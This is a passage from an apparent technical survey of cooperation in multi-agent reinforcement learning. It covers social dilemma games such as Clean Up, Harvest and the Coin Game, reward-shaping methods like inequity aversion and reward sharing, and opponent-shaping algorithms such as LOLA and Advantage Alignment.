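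Agents in both games can also fine each other with a second beam. A hit reduces the target's reward by 50 and the user's by 1. Unlike the beam in Gathering, this one leaves the target in play.

### Why selfish learners free-ride or strip the resource

Hughes and colleagues first trained ordinary independent learners with A3C, a policy-gradient method, and the groups did badly in both games. In Clean Up, an agent earns more in the orchard than by cleaning, as long as enough others are cleaning. Cleaning is also hard to learn, because the apples it produces appear later and elsewhere, and mostly go to other agents.

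Selfish learners sometimes clean the river. In Willis and colleagues' recording of seven trained agents, three cleaned at the start of the episode, left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when the apples had stopped growing.

More capable agents can arrive at the same behaviour by reasoning. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in an extended version of Clean Up, and one agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Each agent saw only its own apple rewards, so it could easily overlook how much the team's cleaning contributed to them. None of the models fully resolved the dilemma.

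In Harvest, the temptation to overpick grows with the size of the group. The agent that picks an apple gets all of it, but everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth. Suppose picking an apple now means the patch grows three fewer apples later. An agent alone gains one and loses three, so it should wait. If seven agents share the patch equally, the picker loses only three sevenths of an apple, so it gains by picking. Willis and colleagues saw such a change when they added agents to Harvest one at a time. With two to four agents, the agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, they ate everything quickly and nothing grew back.

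Some versions of Harvest have a beam that temporarily removes a rival, as in Gathering. *Gossip Agents* (2026) recounts that selfish learners in these versions eventually keep the apples growing by removing one another from play, which leaves fewer agents to harvest them. A lasting supply of apples therefore doesn't prove that agents are helping each other.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, can show the payoffs in a five-agent game, which a two-by-two table cannot. The horizontal axis gives the number of other agents that cooperate. One line shows an agent's payoff if it cooperates too, and the other shows its payoff if it defects. The gap between the lines is how much the agent gains or loses by cooperating. The game has greed if the defection line is higher on the right, where most others cooperate, and fear if it is higher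 on the left, where few do.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, drew such a diagram from 120 people who played Clean Up in groups of five. They counted a player as cooperating if the player cleaned in at least 76 of an episode's 2,000 steps. At the two ends of the diagram, the average numbers of apples per player were:

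| | None of the other four cooperates | All of the other four cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 150.0 | 372.2 |
| **Player defects** | 109.6 | 465.5 |

When everyone else cleans, a player collects 93.3 more apples by defecting, so greed is a reason to defect. When nobody else cleans, a player collects 40.4 more by cleaning, so players have no reason to defect out of fear that others will. This is the pattern of the game Chicken, because everyone wants the river cleaned but would rather someone else did it. The payoff lines for cleaning and defecting must cross somewhere between these two cases, and near that point neither cleaners nor free-riders gain by switching. Even a purely selfish player should clean if nobody else will, which fits the agents that cleaned just enough to restart apple growth.

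McKee and colleagues also estimated directly how cleaning related to the number of apples players collected. Each step a player cleaned beyond the group's average was associated with that player collecting about one apple fewer than the group's average. Each extra step in the group's average was associated with about 3.7 more apples for every member. These figures, like those in the table, come from sorting people by what they chose to do, and a player's choice may have depended on how the episode was going. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the roles of their trained agents. In Clean Up they removed some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest they barred some agents from picking where apples were sparse.

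The diagrams also depend on each game's settings. In Willis and colleagues' seven-agent Clean Up, pollution falls only if at least two agents clean at once, so the group's total reward rises sharply when a second agent cooperates. A lone cleaner may achieve little in this version, and the absence of fear in the human data may not carry over to it. In their version of Harvest, defecting earned an agent more reward than cooperating, however many others cooperated.

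### Adding envy and guilt to the reward

Hughes and colleagues wanted independent learners to cooperate without simply giving them a shared reward. They borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. Each agent i in a group of N learns from an adjusted reward u instead of its own reward r:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

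Both sums run over the other agents j. The first penalizes the agent when others are ahead, which the researchers loosely call envy, and the second penalizes it when it is ahead, which they call guilt. The weights α and β set the strength of the first and second penalties, respectively.

The quantity e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. At each step, the old total shrinks by a fixed factor and the new reward is added. Without this smoothing, an agent would appear well rewarded in the step when it ate an apple and unrewarded in the next. The method requires every agent to see everyone's running total.

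The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent's running total is 1 and the other four have 3 each. Its envy penalty is 5 × 2 = 10 per step, equal to the reward for ten apples. If it has 3 and the others have 1 each, its guilt penalty is only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

Guilt helped in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning and the group collected many apples. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this gives the others more apples, and it soon learns the connection by trial and error. Envy did not help, because an envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the fine does not make cleaning any more attractive.

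In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. The lead changes quickly with the exact arrangement of apples, so the guilt penalty is a noisy signal for learning restraint. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent was enough. When others overharvested, that agent fell behind and fined them while they were doing it.

This policing lost the groups much of their harvest, because each fine destroys 51 points between the two agents, the value of 51 apples. Envy can also lead to obstruction. In a small test game, two agents had separate rooms and one had twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other's remaining apples, and envious agents pressed it although they gained no apples.

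Guilty agents wasted nothing on fines, but they were easy to exploit and kept up cooperation only when they made up a large part of the group.

### Why an early penalty is easier to learn from

The extra reward terms change both which behaviour is rewarded and when the agent gets that feedback. A free-rider in Clean Up normally loses reward only much later, when the apples run out, so it is unlikely to learn that its earlier behaviour contributed to the loss. A guilt penalty lowers its reward while it is still eating more than its share.

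Hughes and colleagues separated the two effects by delaying the penalties. Delayed guilt penalties no longer improved the harvest in Clean Up, and delayed envy penalties no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. If the penalties had worked only by making selfishness less profitable over the whole episode, the delay should have mattered much less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from easier credit assignment.

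A short calculation explains why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run a defector gets d, a cooperator gets the smaller amount c, and x of the N agents cooperate. A defector is then ahead of the group's average by (d − c)x/N. If guilt takes away g times that lead, the defector is left with

d − g(d − c)x/N,

which is less than c once x/N is greater than 1/g. With g = 2, cooperating is better even in the short run once more than half the group cooperates. (The weight g is not comparable with the 0.05 above, which applies to rewards added up over many steps.) Below that share, guilt is too weak to change anyone's choice.

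Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation that has already begun, but it is less effective at starting it. In Clean Up, agents get no apples until some of them clean, so early training produces several cleaners. In Harvest, agents first learn to grab apples, so there is little cooperation for guilt to sustain, while envious agents have plenty of grabbing to punish. This explanation fits the results in both games, but it relies on an assumption about the order in which agents learn these behaviors.

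### When equal outcomes are the wrong target

Comparing rewards makes sense if a higher reward is a sign of selfishness. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) object in *Fairness over Equality* that agents may also earn different amounts because they differ in ability or position. In their example, one of two prisoners serves five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If he betrays a partner who stays loyal, he serves five years and the partner serves three. A rule that compares raw outcomes treats the betrayer as worse off, so by this rule the loyal partner should feel guilty.

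They tested the objection in Harvest with ten agents, five receiving a reward of 0.5 per apple and five receiving 1.5. With the envy and guilt terms, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the others collected the remaining apples. A second method, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the balance between its own rewards and other agents' differs from a target. With equality as the target, low-reward agents learned to attack high-reward ones specifically, because knocking them out of play narrowed the reward gap. In both cases, the push towards equal outcomes made some agents less useful to the group or harmful to it.

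The remedy of Demir and colleagues is to measure each agent against its own range. An agent's running total becomes

(current total − lowest total so far) / (highest total so far − lowest total so far).

In the prison example, the loyal partner's three-year sentence is the worst he can get and scores 0, while the betrayer's five-year sentence is the best he can get and scores 1, so the betrayer now correctly counts as better off. The researchers also gave agents with more influence a heavier social penalty, and let agents estimate the standing of others from what they could see or hear from neighbours. With these changes, low-reward agents in Harvest no longer singled out high-reward ones, and both types actively collected apples.

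The experiments compare the old methods with all three changes together, so we cannot tell how much the new measure of fairness contributed by itself. The researchers also had to choose the heavier penalties by hand. The measure depends on what an agent has experienced, so an agent that has never done well will appear to be near the best it can do when it is only near the best it has done so far. Still, the objection is sound. It may even apply to Clean Up with identical agents, since a full-time cleaner is worse placed to collect apples than the other agents, but Demir and colleagues did not test that game.

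*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) takes another approach to the problem of seeing other agents' rewards. Each agent estimates how well another is doing by applying a model of its own rewards to what the other observes. This could mislead an agent whose neighbours value apples differently, and the paper's tests include unequal rewards.

### Weighing oneself, one's team and everyone

A designer can base part of an agent's reward on what others earn instead of penalising inequality. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) studied how large that part has to be. An agent's credo is three weights that add up to 1, applied to its own reward, its team's average reward and the average reward of all agents.

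The researchers began with the donation game, fixing the benefit b at 5 and setting the cost c to 1, 2 or 3. Helping lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises the pair's average reward by (b − c)/2. If the agent divides its weight between its own reward and the pair's average, helping is worthwhile when the weight on the average is at least 2c/(b + c). This is the earlier c/b threshold in another form.

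An agent that cares only about its team has to consider whom it might meet. If its partner is a teammate with probability ν, and it must choose before knowing, helping changes its expected reward by ν(b − c)/2 − (1 − ν)c. With five equal teams, ν is 0.2 when all teams are equally likely, and the researchers also tried 0.5:

| Cost c | Weight on everyone needed | Gain from helping, team only, ν = 0.2 | Gain from helping, team only, ν = 0.5 |
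|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.57 | −1.3 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.2 | −1.0 |

These values follow from the derivation in the paper's appendix. The simplified condition in the main text omits a factor of (b + c)/2 from the team term, so it understates how strongly team loyalty pushes an agent either way.

Radke and colleagues then trained 25 deep Q-learners in five teams. Agents rewarded only for their own payoffs quickly learned to defect against everyone, while agents rewarded equally for everyone's payoffs learned to cooperate. Cooperation fell as the cost rose. Surprisingly, agents rewarded only for their team's payoffs learned to cooperate in five of the nine combinations of cost and ν, although the payoffs favoured helping in just one.

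The agents could see which team a partner belonged to, so they could have helped teammates and refused strangers. Helping a stranger only lowers the team's reward, yet when c = 1 and ν = 0.2, nearly all the agents helped strangers too. The researchers suggest that the strong rewards from teammates also affected how agents treated others, but they did not test this. Helping strangers may be a learning artefact, like the cooperation that Geng and colleagues traced to poor exploration.

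In Clean Up, Radke and colleagues used six agents in three teams of two and tried 21 credos, with eight training runs for each. Purely selfish agents did worst, as expected, but agents with fully shared rewards did not do best:

| Weight on self | Weight on team | Weight on everyone | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
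| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |

With fully shared rewards, four agents typically cleaned and only two picked apples. The cleaners received the same share as the pickers whatever they did, so they had little reason to discover that the group needed more pickers. Giving each agent a weight of 0.2 on its own apples was enough to move two agents from cleaning to picking, and the two remaining cleaners still received enough reward from the pickers' apples to keep cleaning.

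Free-riding returned when agents were too self-interested. With weights of 0.4 on self and 0.6 on team, only one team divided the work properly. In another, the agent that should have cleaned kept leaving to pick apples, relying on the first team's cleaner. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, two teams each supplied a cleaner.

Agents can therefore help too much. Each extra agent that cleans the river gives up apples it could have picked, and beyond a certain point the extra cleaning no longer makes up for that loss. It is less certain exactly which credo is best, because the researchers picked the highest scores from 21 settings after seeing the results.

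### Measuring how much reward agents must exchange

The self-interest level, introduced earlier for the donation game, is the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while still having reason to cooperate. In a gridworld nobody can read it off a payoff table, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training. An agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The method has three stages:

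1. Train a single agent, then add others one at a time with no exchange of rewards, until the group is complete and its members have every reason to act selfishly.
2. Lower s in steps and continue training at each one.
3. Take the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any step.

Starting from selfish agents makes this a demanding test. If the exchange can make them cooperate, it should also work for agents that have not already learned to act selfishly. With seven agents, the reward is fully shared at s = 1/7, or about 0.14.

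| Game | Self-interest level | Weight on another's apple, relative to one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

The last column shows the same result in another form. An agent that keeps 29% of its reward gives each of the six others only about 12%, so its own apples still count about two and a half times as much to it as any other agent's. By that ratio, the two games resemble a donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of about 2. The comparison is loose, because a trained agent's threshold depends on how hard cooperation is to learn as well as how much reward an agent gives up by cooperating.

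In Harvest, the group's average total reward jumped from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up it rose gradually, from 3,646 at s = 0.33 to 4,173 at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25. Because the rise was gradual, the self-interest level reported for Clean Up depends on the statistical cut-off. Willis and colleagues ruled out s = 0.29 because its total was worse than the best with a p-value of 0.06, below their cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same level as Harvest. Five training runs per setting are too few to tell which game requires lower self-interest.

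Externality Mushrooms, the third game, has no such level. Exchanging rewards did not raise the group's total there, and a Schelling diagram showed that the total was highest with one defector, so the game did not meet the researchers' definition of a social dilemma.

As in the credo study, agents in both Harvest and Clean Up did best when they kept more of their own reward than full sharing would allow. The differences in Clean Up were too small to be statistically reliable, but two research groups using different methods found the same pattern. After the exchange, one of the part-time cleaners in Clean Up began cleaning full-time. It picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the other agents earned.

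In Harvest, exchanging rewards gave the agents a reason to cooperate but did not teach them to coordinate. Even the best group of seven collected less than one well-trained agent did alone. With fully shared rewards, all seven would have earned more if six had stood in a corner while the seventh did the picking.

### Reputation in human groups

McKee and colleagues paid the people in their study according to the points they earned, and the participants had no agreement to share their earnings. Each group of five played seven episodes in which members could identify one another and seven in which they could not. In the identifiable episodes, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each member contributed to the cleaning. In the anonymous episodes, the other players all looked alike and a player saw only their own bar.

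Groups cleaned for an average of 396 steps and earned 1,227 points when members were identifiable, compared with 337 steps and 982 points when they were anonymous. Players also reported caring much more about what others thought of their cleaning when everyone could see it. Identifiable players risk their reputation if they free-ride, although the apples they give up by cleaning stay the same.

McKee and colleagues built the same idea into learning agents. They penalised an agent for cleaning less than the group's average and, much more lightly, for cleaning more. These penalties resemble the envy and guilt terms, but they depend on differences in work instead of reward. The agents earned 604 points per group when they had full information and 339 in the anonymous condition, where they knew only what those nearby had contributed.

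Agents that lose reward for cleaning less than others will naturally clean more when they can see how much others clean. The model's more informative prediction was that groups with identifiable members would take turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. Human groups also took turns more when members were identifiable, but the effect was small. On a scale from 0, where one person takes every turn, to 1, where all five rotate, the human score rose from 0.58 to 0.62, while the agents' score rose from 0.56 to 0.75. The researchers estimated that turn-taking accounted for a little under a third of the extra points that human groups earned when members were identifiable.

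When agents take turns cleaning, none of them has to give up apples for the whole episode. The credo groups did well with permanent cleaners because the cleaners also received reward from the pickers' apples, whereas a permanent cleaner gets nothing without any sharing.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Sharing rewards gives an agent a reason to clean, but it does not stop one agent from doing all the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others' rewards with a preference for equal ones. With X for the agent's own return, Y for its partner's (both positive) and α now the weight on itself, the agent maximises

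u = (αX^ρ + (1 − α)Y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalize inequality more. In Clean Up, Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Suppose the agent does all the cleaning and gets 20 apples while its partner gets 180. The weighted sum is 132, compared with 100 if each gets 100 apples. With ρ = 0.2 the value drops to about 102, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer being the only cleaner. If the agent gets 180 apples and its partner gets 20, the value is only about 43.

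The researchers tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They compared their method with selfish learning, a fully shared reward, and the envy and guilt terms of Hughes and colleagues. In Harvest they used ρ = 0.6. The pairs' combined rewards per step were:

| Method | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.72 |
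| Fully shared reward | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Envy and guilt | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.49 |

In Clean Up, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs with the new method, in two with envy and guilt, and in none with the other two methods. With a fully shared reward, one agent always cleaned while the other ate. That division of labour worked well for the six agents in the credo study, but here a lone cleaner with an unreliable beam could not keep up with the pollution. How many cleaners a group needs depends on its size and on how fast the river becomes polluted.

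Wei and colleagues varied the two preferences separately. In Clean Up, more altruism led to more cleaning, while a stronger preference for fairness spread the work and the apples more evenly but added little to the total. In Harvest, altruism produced most of the benefit, and a preference for fairness made a difference only when it was extreme. This is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' finding that guilt had a weak effect in Harvest.

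The gains in Clean Up are large and are based on ten runs per method. The gains in Harvest are less certain, because the researchers trained every method there with the same single random seed. Both comparisons involved only two agents, so they do not show whether the method would work in the groups of five to seven where selfish agents used up all the resources in Harvest.

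## The Coin Game and learning to reciprocate

Envy, guilt and shared rewards make agents cooperate by changing what they value. Another approach leaves two agents selfish but has each treat the other according to how the other has behaved. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced the Coin Game, a gridworld that has become a standard test for such methods.

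### What an agent gives up by leaving a coin

A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid, where red and blue coins appear one at a time. An agent collects a coin by moving onto it and gets 1 point, whatever the colour. If the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. An agent cooperates by leaving the other's coins alone.

Suppose both agents go for every coin, half the coins are red, and each agent is equally likely to arrive first. For the red agent, each coin then has one of four equally likely results:

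- It takes a red coin and gets 1.
- It takes a blue coin and gets 1.
- The blue agent takes a blue coin, and the red agent gets 0.
- The blue agent takes a red coin, and the red agent loses 2.

These add up to zero, so the red agent earns nothing on average, and neither does the blue one. If each agent collects only its own coins, it gets 1 point from half the coins, an average of 0.5 points per coin.

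If only the red agent goes for coins of both colours, it gets all the red coins and half the blue ones, for an average of 0.75 per coin. The blue agent averages −0.25 because its penalties outweigh the reward from the few coins it still collects. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* gives the same values of 0.5 and 0 but lists 1.5 for the lone defector. That would be its expected total over two coins, one of each colour, which is also 0.75 per coin.

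Under these assumptions, the Coin Game is a donation game. The red agent gives up 0.25 points per coin by leaving the blue coins. The blue agent gains 0.75, of which 0.25 comes from collecting more coins and 0.5 from avoiding penalties. So c/b is one third, and even moderately patient agents could sustain cooperation if each responded to the other's actions.

### Why independent learners take every coin anyway

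Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of selfish agents, which learned to pick up coins of both colours. Taking a coin earns a point at once, and the penalty falls on the other agent. As in Gathering, the agents could not respond to a partner's earlier actions, because they saw only the current board, which does not show who took the last coin.

Giving agents a memory is not enough for them to learn to cooperate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, but their independent learners still collected coins without regard to colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same problem in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where agents remembered the previous round. The game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round, so permanent punishment could have sustained cooperation even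 when the temptation to defect was large. But agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the researchers made exploiting a cooperator less profitable than cooperating with it, which meant the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Cooperation is even harder to learn in the Coin Game because, as *LOQA* (2024) points out, an agent has to learn to take coins before it can learn whether to cooperate. By then its partner is probably chasing every coin too, so an agent that starts to hold back loses points.

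### Switching between two policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution adapts tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A gridworld has no single cooperative move to copy. Their agent instead learns two complete policies in advance and switches between them during the game:

1. Train a pair of agents on the sum of both agents' rewards to get a cooperative policy. Train another pair on their own rewards to get a defecting policy.
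2. Start the game with the cooperative policy.
3. Whenever the partner makes a different move from the one the cooperative policy recommends, simulate many continuations from each of the two moves, with both agents cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is what it gained by deviating.
4. Add this gain to a running total.
5. When the total passes a threshold, calculate how many steps of the defecting policy would cost the partner more than it gained.
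6. Defect for that many steps, then reset the total and cooperate again.

In the simplified Coin Game above, a thief gains 1 point by stealing a coin, but earns 0.5 points less per coin when both players grab than when both cooperate. The punishment must therefore last for more than two coins. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, a new coin takes about ten steps to appear, so the agent would have to defect for more than 20 steps.

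They played the policies against each other on a five-by-five board, with 1,000 games for each pairing. The average total points for the agent named in each row were:

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Always defects** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **Switches** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A partner of the switching agent gets 65 by cooperating and only 32 by defecting, so it has good reason to cooperate. It would do better to defect against an agent that always cooperates. The switching agent still loses a little to a permanent defector, because it returns to cooperation after each punishment and the defector exploits it again.

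We can also use the table to check the assumption that both agents are equally likely to reach a contested coin. If every pairing had about the same number of coins, the defector's reward of 109 and the cooperator's reward of −56 both imply that the defector reached about 60% of the cooperator's coins first. Defecting against a cooperator therefore earned the defector somewhat more, and harmed the cooperator more, than in the simple calculation.

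Judging the partner by its gains instead of its moves was essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that defected permanently once its partner made a move that its cooperative policy would not have made. Two copies of this agent scored only 2 points each, no better than two defectors, because they treated any unexpected move as defection, even when it was just another harmless way to walk to a coin.

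When the researchers paired a new selfish learner with a fixed switching agent, the learner came to cooperate, and both earned more points than two selfish agents would. When they paired the learner with a fixed cooperator, it exploited the cooperator. Foerster and colleagues object that methods like this write reciprocity into the program by hand, which limits how widely they apply. The designer has to decide in advance what cooperation means and when to punish, while an agent that learned to reciprocate would not need those instructions.

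### Anticipating the other agent's next lesson

Foerster and colleagues tried to build such an agent with LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). An ordinary learner changes its policy to get more reward given the other agent's current policy, while a LOLA agent does so given the policy the other agent will have after its next learning step. Learning that accounts for how one's own behaviour changes what the other agent learns is called opponent shaping.

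To see how it works, suppose each policy has a single adjustable number, x for the LOLA agent and y for the other. Let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. LOLA assumes that the other agent will move y in the direction that raises V₂, by η times the slope ∂V₂/∂y. The LOLA agent then changes x by

δ × [∂V₁/∂x + η × (∂V₁/∂y) × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)].

Here δ is the agent's own learning rate. The first term in the brackets, the ordinary update, is how much the agent would gain by changing x if the other agent stayed the same. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂y is how much the agent would gain from a change in the other's policy, and ∂²V₂/∂x∂y is how much a change in x would alter the direction of the other's learning. Real networks have thousands of adjustable numbers, so these slopes become vectors and matrices, but the calculation is the same.

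In a repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the same ratio as in the Coin Game, agent 2 helps with probability y. Agent 1 returns help with probability x and never helps otherwise. The average returns per round are V₁ = 3y − xy and V₂ = 3xy − y. At x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, the ordinary slope ∂V₁/∂x is −0.5, because returning help lowers agent 1's payoff while y stays fixed. An independent learner therefore returns help less often. LOLA adds a shaping term, which is 0.1 × 2.8 × 3 = 0.84 when η = 0.1. The total is then 0.34, so a LOLA agent returns help more often. Once x passes one third, agent 2 gets a higher payoff by helping and starts learning to help.

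If agent 1 could not make its help depend on agent 2's, the mixed slope ∂²V₂/∂x∂y would be zero and LOLA would make no difference. LOLA therefore matters only in games where agents can respond to each other.

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and behaved like tit-for-tat players 81% of the time, while pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98.

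In the Coin Game, when LOLA agents could read each other's network parameters directly, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour. By the payoffs above, each agent would earn about 0.3 points per coin, compared with 0.5 for perfect cooperation and 0 for indiscriminate collecting. When the agents had to estimate each other's policy from actions, the share fell to about 60%, which reduces each agent's payoff to about 0.1 points per coin, a fifth of what full cooperation would give.

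When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner, although the other is trying to shape it too. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt to its influence. It adds that LOLA can move agents away from stable outcomes they have already reached. Foerster and colleagues tried correcting the assumption by one level, with an agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA, but this did not help. Against a LOLA agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it scored −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA agents got with each other.

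### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced LOLA's look-ahead with a much simpler calculation. It uses the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would get on average in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment does the same with an adjusted advantage. If A is the agent's own advantage and B is the other agent's, the adjusted value at step t is

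A*ₜ = Aₜ + βγ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …) × Bₜ.

The first part, Aₜ, is what the agent itself gains from the current action. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting for more. Bₜ is how good the current step is for the other agent. The weight β controls how much reciprocity matters compared with the agent's immediate interest, and γ is the usual discount factor. Multiplying the past by Bₜ gives four cases:

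| | Current step is good for the other | Current step is bad for the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Past has gone well for the agent** | Action becomes more likely | Action becomes less likely |
| **Past has gone badly for the agent** | Action becomes less likely | Action becomes more likely |

Suppose the red agent takes a blue coin, with an advantage of 1 for itself and −2 for the blue agent. Let β be 0.25, the weight Duque and colleagues used in the Coin Game, and let γ be 1. If the red agent's past advantages add up to +3, the adjusted advantage is 1 + 0.25 × 3 × (−2) = −0.5, so it learns to leave the coin. If they add up to −3, the adjusted advantage is 2.5, and it learns to take the coin more readily than a selfish agent would.

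Duque and colleagues derived the formula from assumptions about the other agent, though it looks like a hand-written rule for tit-for-tat. They assumed that the other agent is learning to maximise its return and that it chooses actions with higher expected returns more often. Under these assumptions, an agent can influence its partner's choices by changing what each of the partner's actions will earn. They also proved that, under some technical conditions, LOLA's update has the same general form.

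When both agents are already playing best replies to each other, all the advantages are zero and the correction disappears. Duque and colleagues present this as a guarantee of stability. It also means the correction cannot change the behavior of two agents that have fully settled into taking every coin, so it has to take effect earlier in training.

In the Coin Game, agents trained this way cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues report that their agents performed much like those trained with LOQA, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. *LOQA* gives an average reward of 0.3 when two LOQA agents play each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA agents averaged −0.05, close to the −0.03 for POLA, a refinement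 of LOLA from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). These experiments used a three-by-three grid, and Duque and colleagues give the penalty for a stolen coin as 3 instead of 2, so the scores are not directly comparable with Lerer and Peysakhovich's.

The results may also be hard to reproduce. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues checked each method against its published results before including it in a tournament. They excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment because neither passed. One failed attempt does not refute the original results, but it is a reason to give them less weight until someone else reproduces them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models.

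### From mutual extortion to cooperation

All of these methods add something to ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that selfish agents can learn to cooperate without any such addition if they train against a varied enough set of partners.

The learning agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of a donation game where b = 2 and c = 1. Each had a recurrent network that took in the whole history of the episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed player drawn at random from a large pool. A fixed player was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The learning agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work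 this out from the partner's behaviour.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The other, which they introduced, trains a network to predict the next observation, action and reward. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the action that turns out better. With both algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

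The explanation depends on extortion, a way of exploiting a partner that adapts. Suppose an agent never helps a partner that defects, but helps in 60% of rounds if the partner always helps. The partner then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 per round, more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection, so a partner that seeks more reward will learn to help. The extortioner averages 1.4. It only has to help in more than half the rounds, a threshold that again equals c/b.

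Weis and colleagues tested each step of the explanation separately:

1. They trained agents only against the pool of fixed players. The agents learned to recognise a partner's strategy and move to the best reply within a single episode.
2. They froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within the episode, and further training strengthened the change until both cooperated.

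With the full pool, each learning agent is both an extorter and a target of extortion. Half its partners are unfamiliar fixed players, so it has to keep adapting within an episode, which leaves it open to extortion by other learning agents. Over many episodes, the learning agents learn to extort each other, and this mutual pressure leads to cooperation.

Two ablations, experiments that each remove one part of the setup, support this account. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start who its partner was, giving it either the exact probabilities of a fixed player or a signal that it faced another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed players, so learning agents met only each other. Both changes led to mutual defection. An agent that knows its partner's strategy from the start doesn't need to work it out during the episode, so the partner has less opportunity to influence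 it.

The first ablation is more surprising, since one might expect better information about a partner to make cooperation easier. The second is a less controlled test of removing the fixed players for the predictive method, because the researchers also replaced the games between fixed players that the method normally learns from before training. For A2C, they removed only the fixed players, and the A2C agents defected too.

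When two A2C extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The predictive agents did not have this problem.

The result also covers only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating and defecting are single actions and five random numbers are enough to define a usable partner. In the Coin Game, a random policy would mostly wander about the grid, so researchers would probably have to train many competent partners before they had a varied pool. Nobody knows yet whether extortion would lead to cooperation there in the same way.

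### Reciprocity without the other agent's rewards

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) also uses two policies, but its agent doesn't need to know its partner's rewards. Instead, the agent estimates them as the rewards it would receive in the partner's place.

The agent learns Q(own action, partner's action), the return it expects from each combination of actions. It also learns to predict how the partner will respond to each action it might take. It then calculates a cooperative value for each of its actions:

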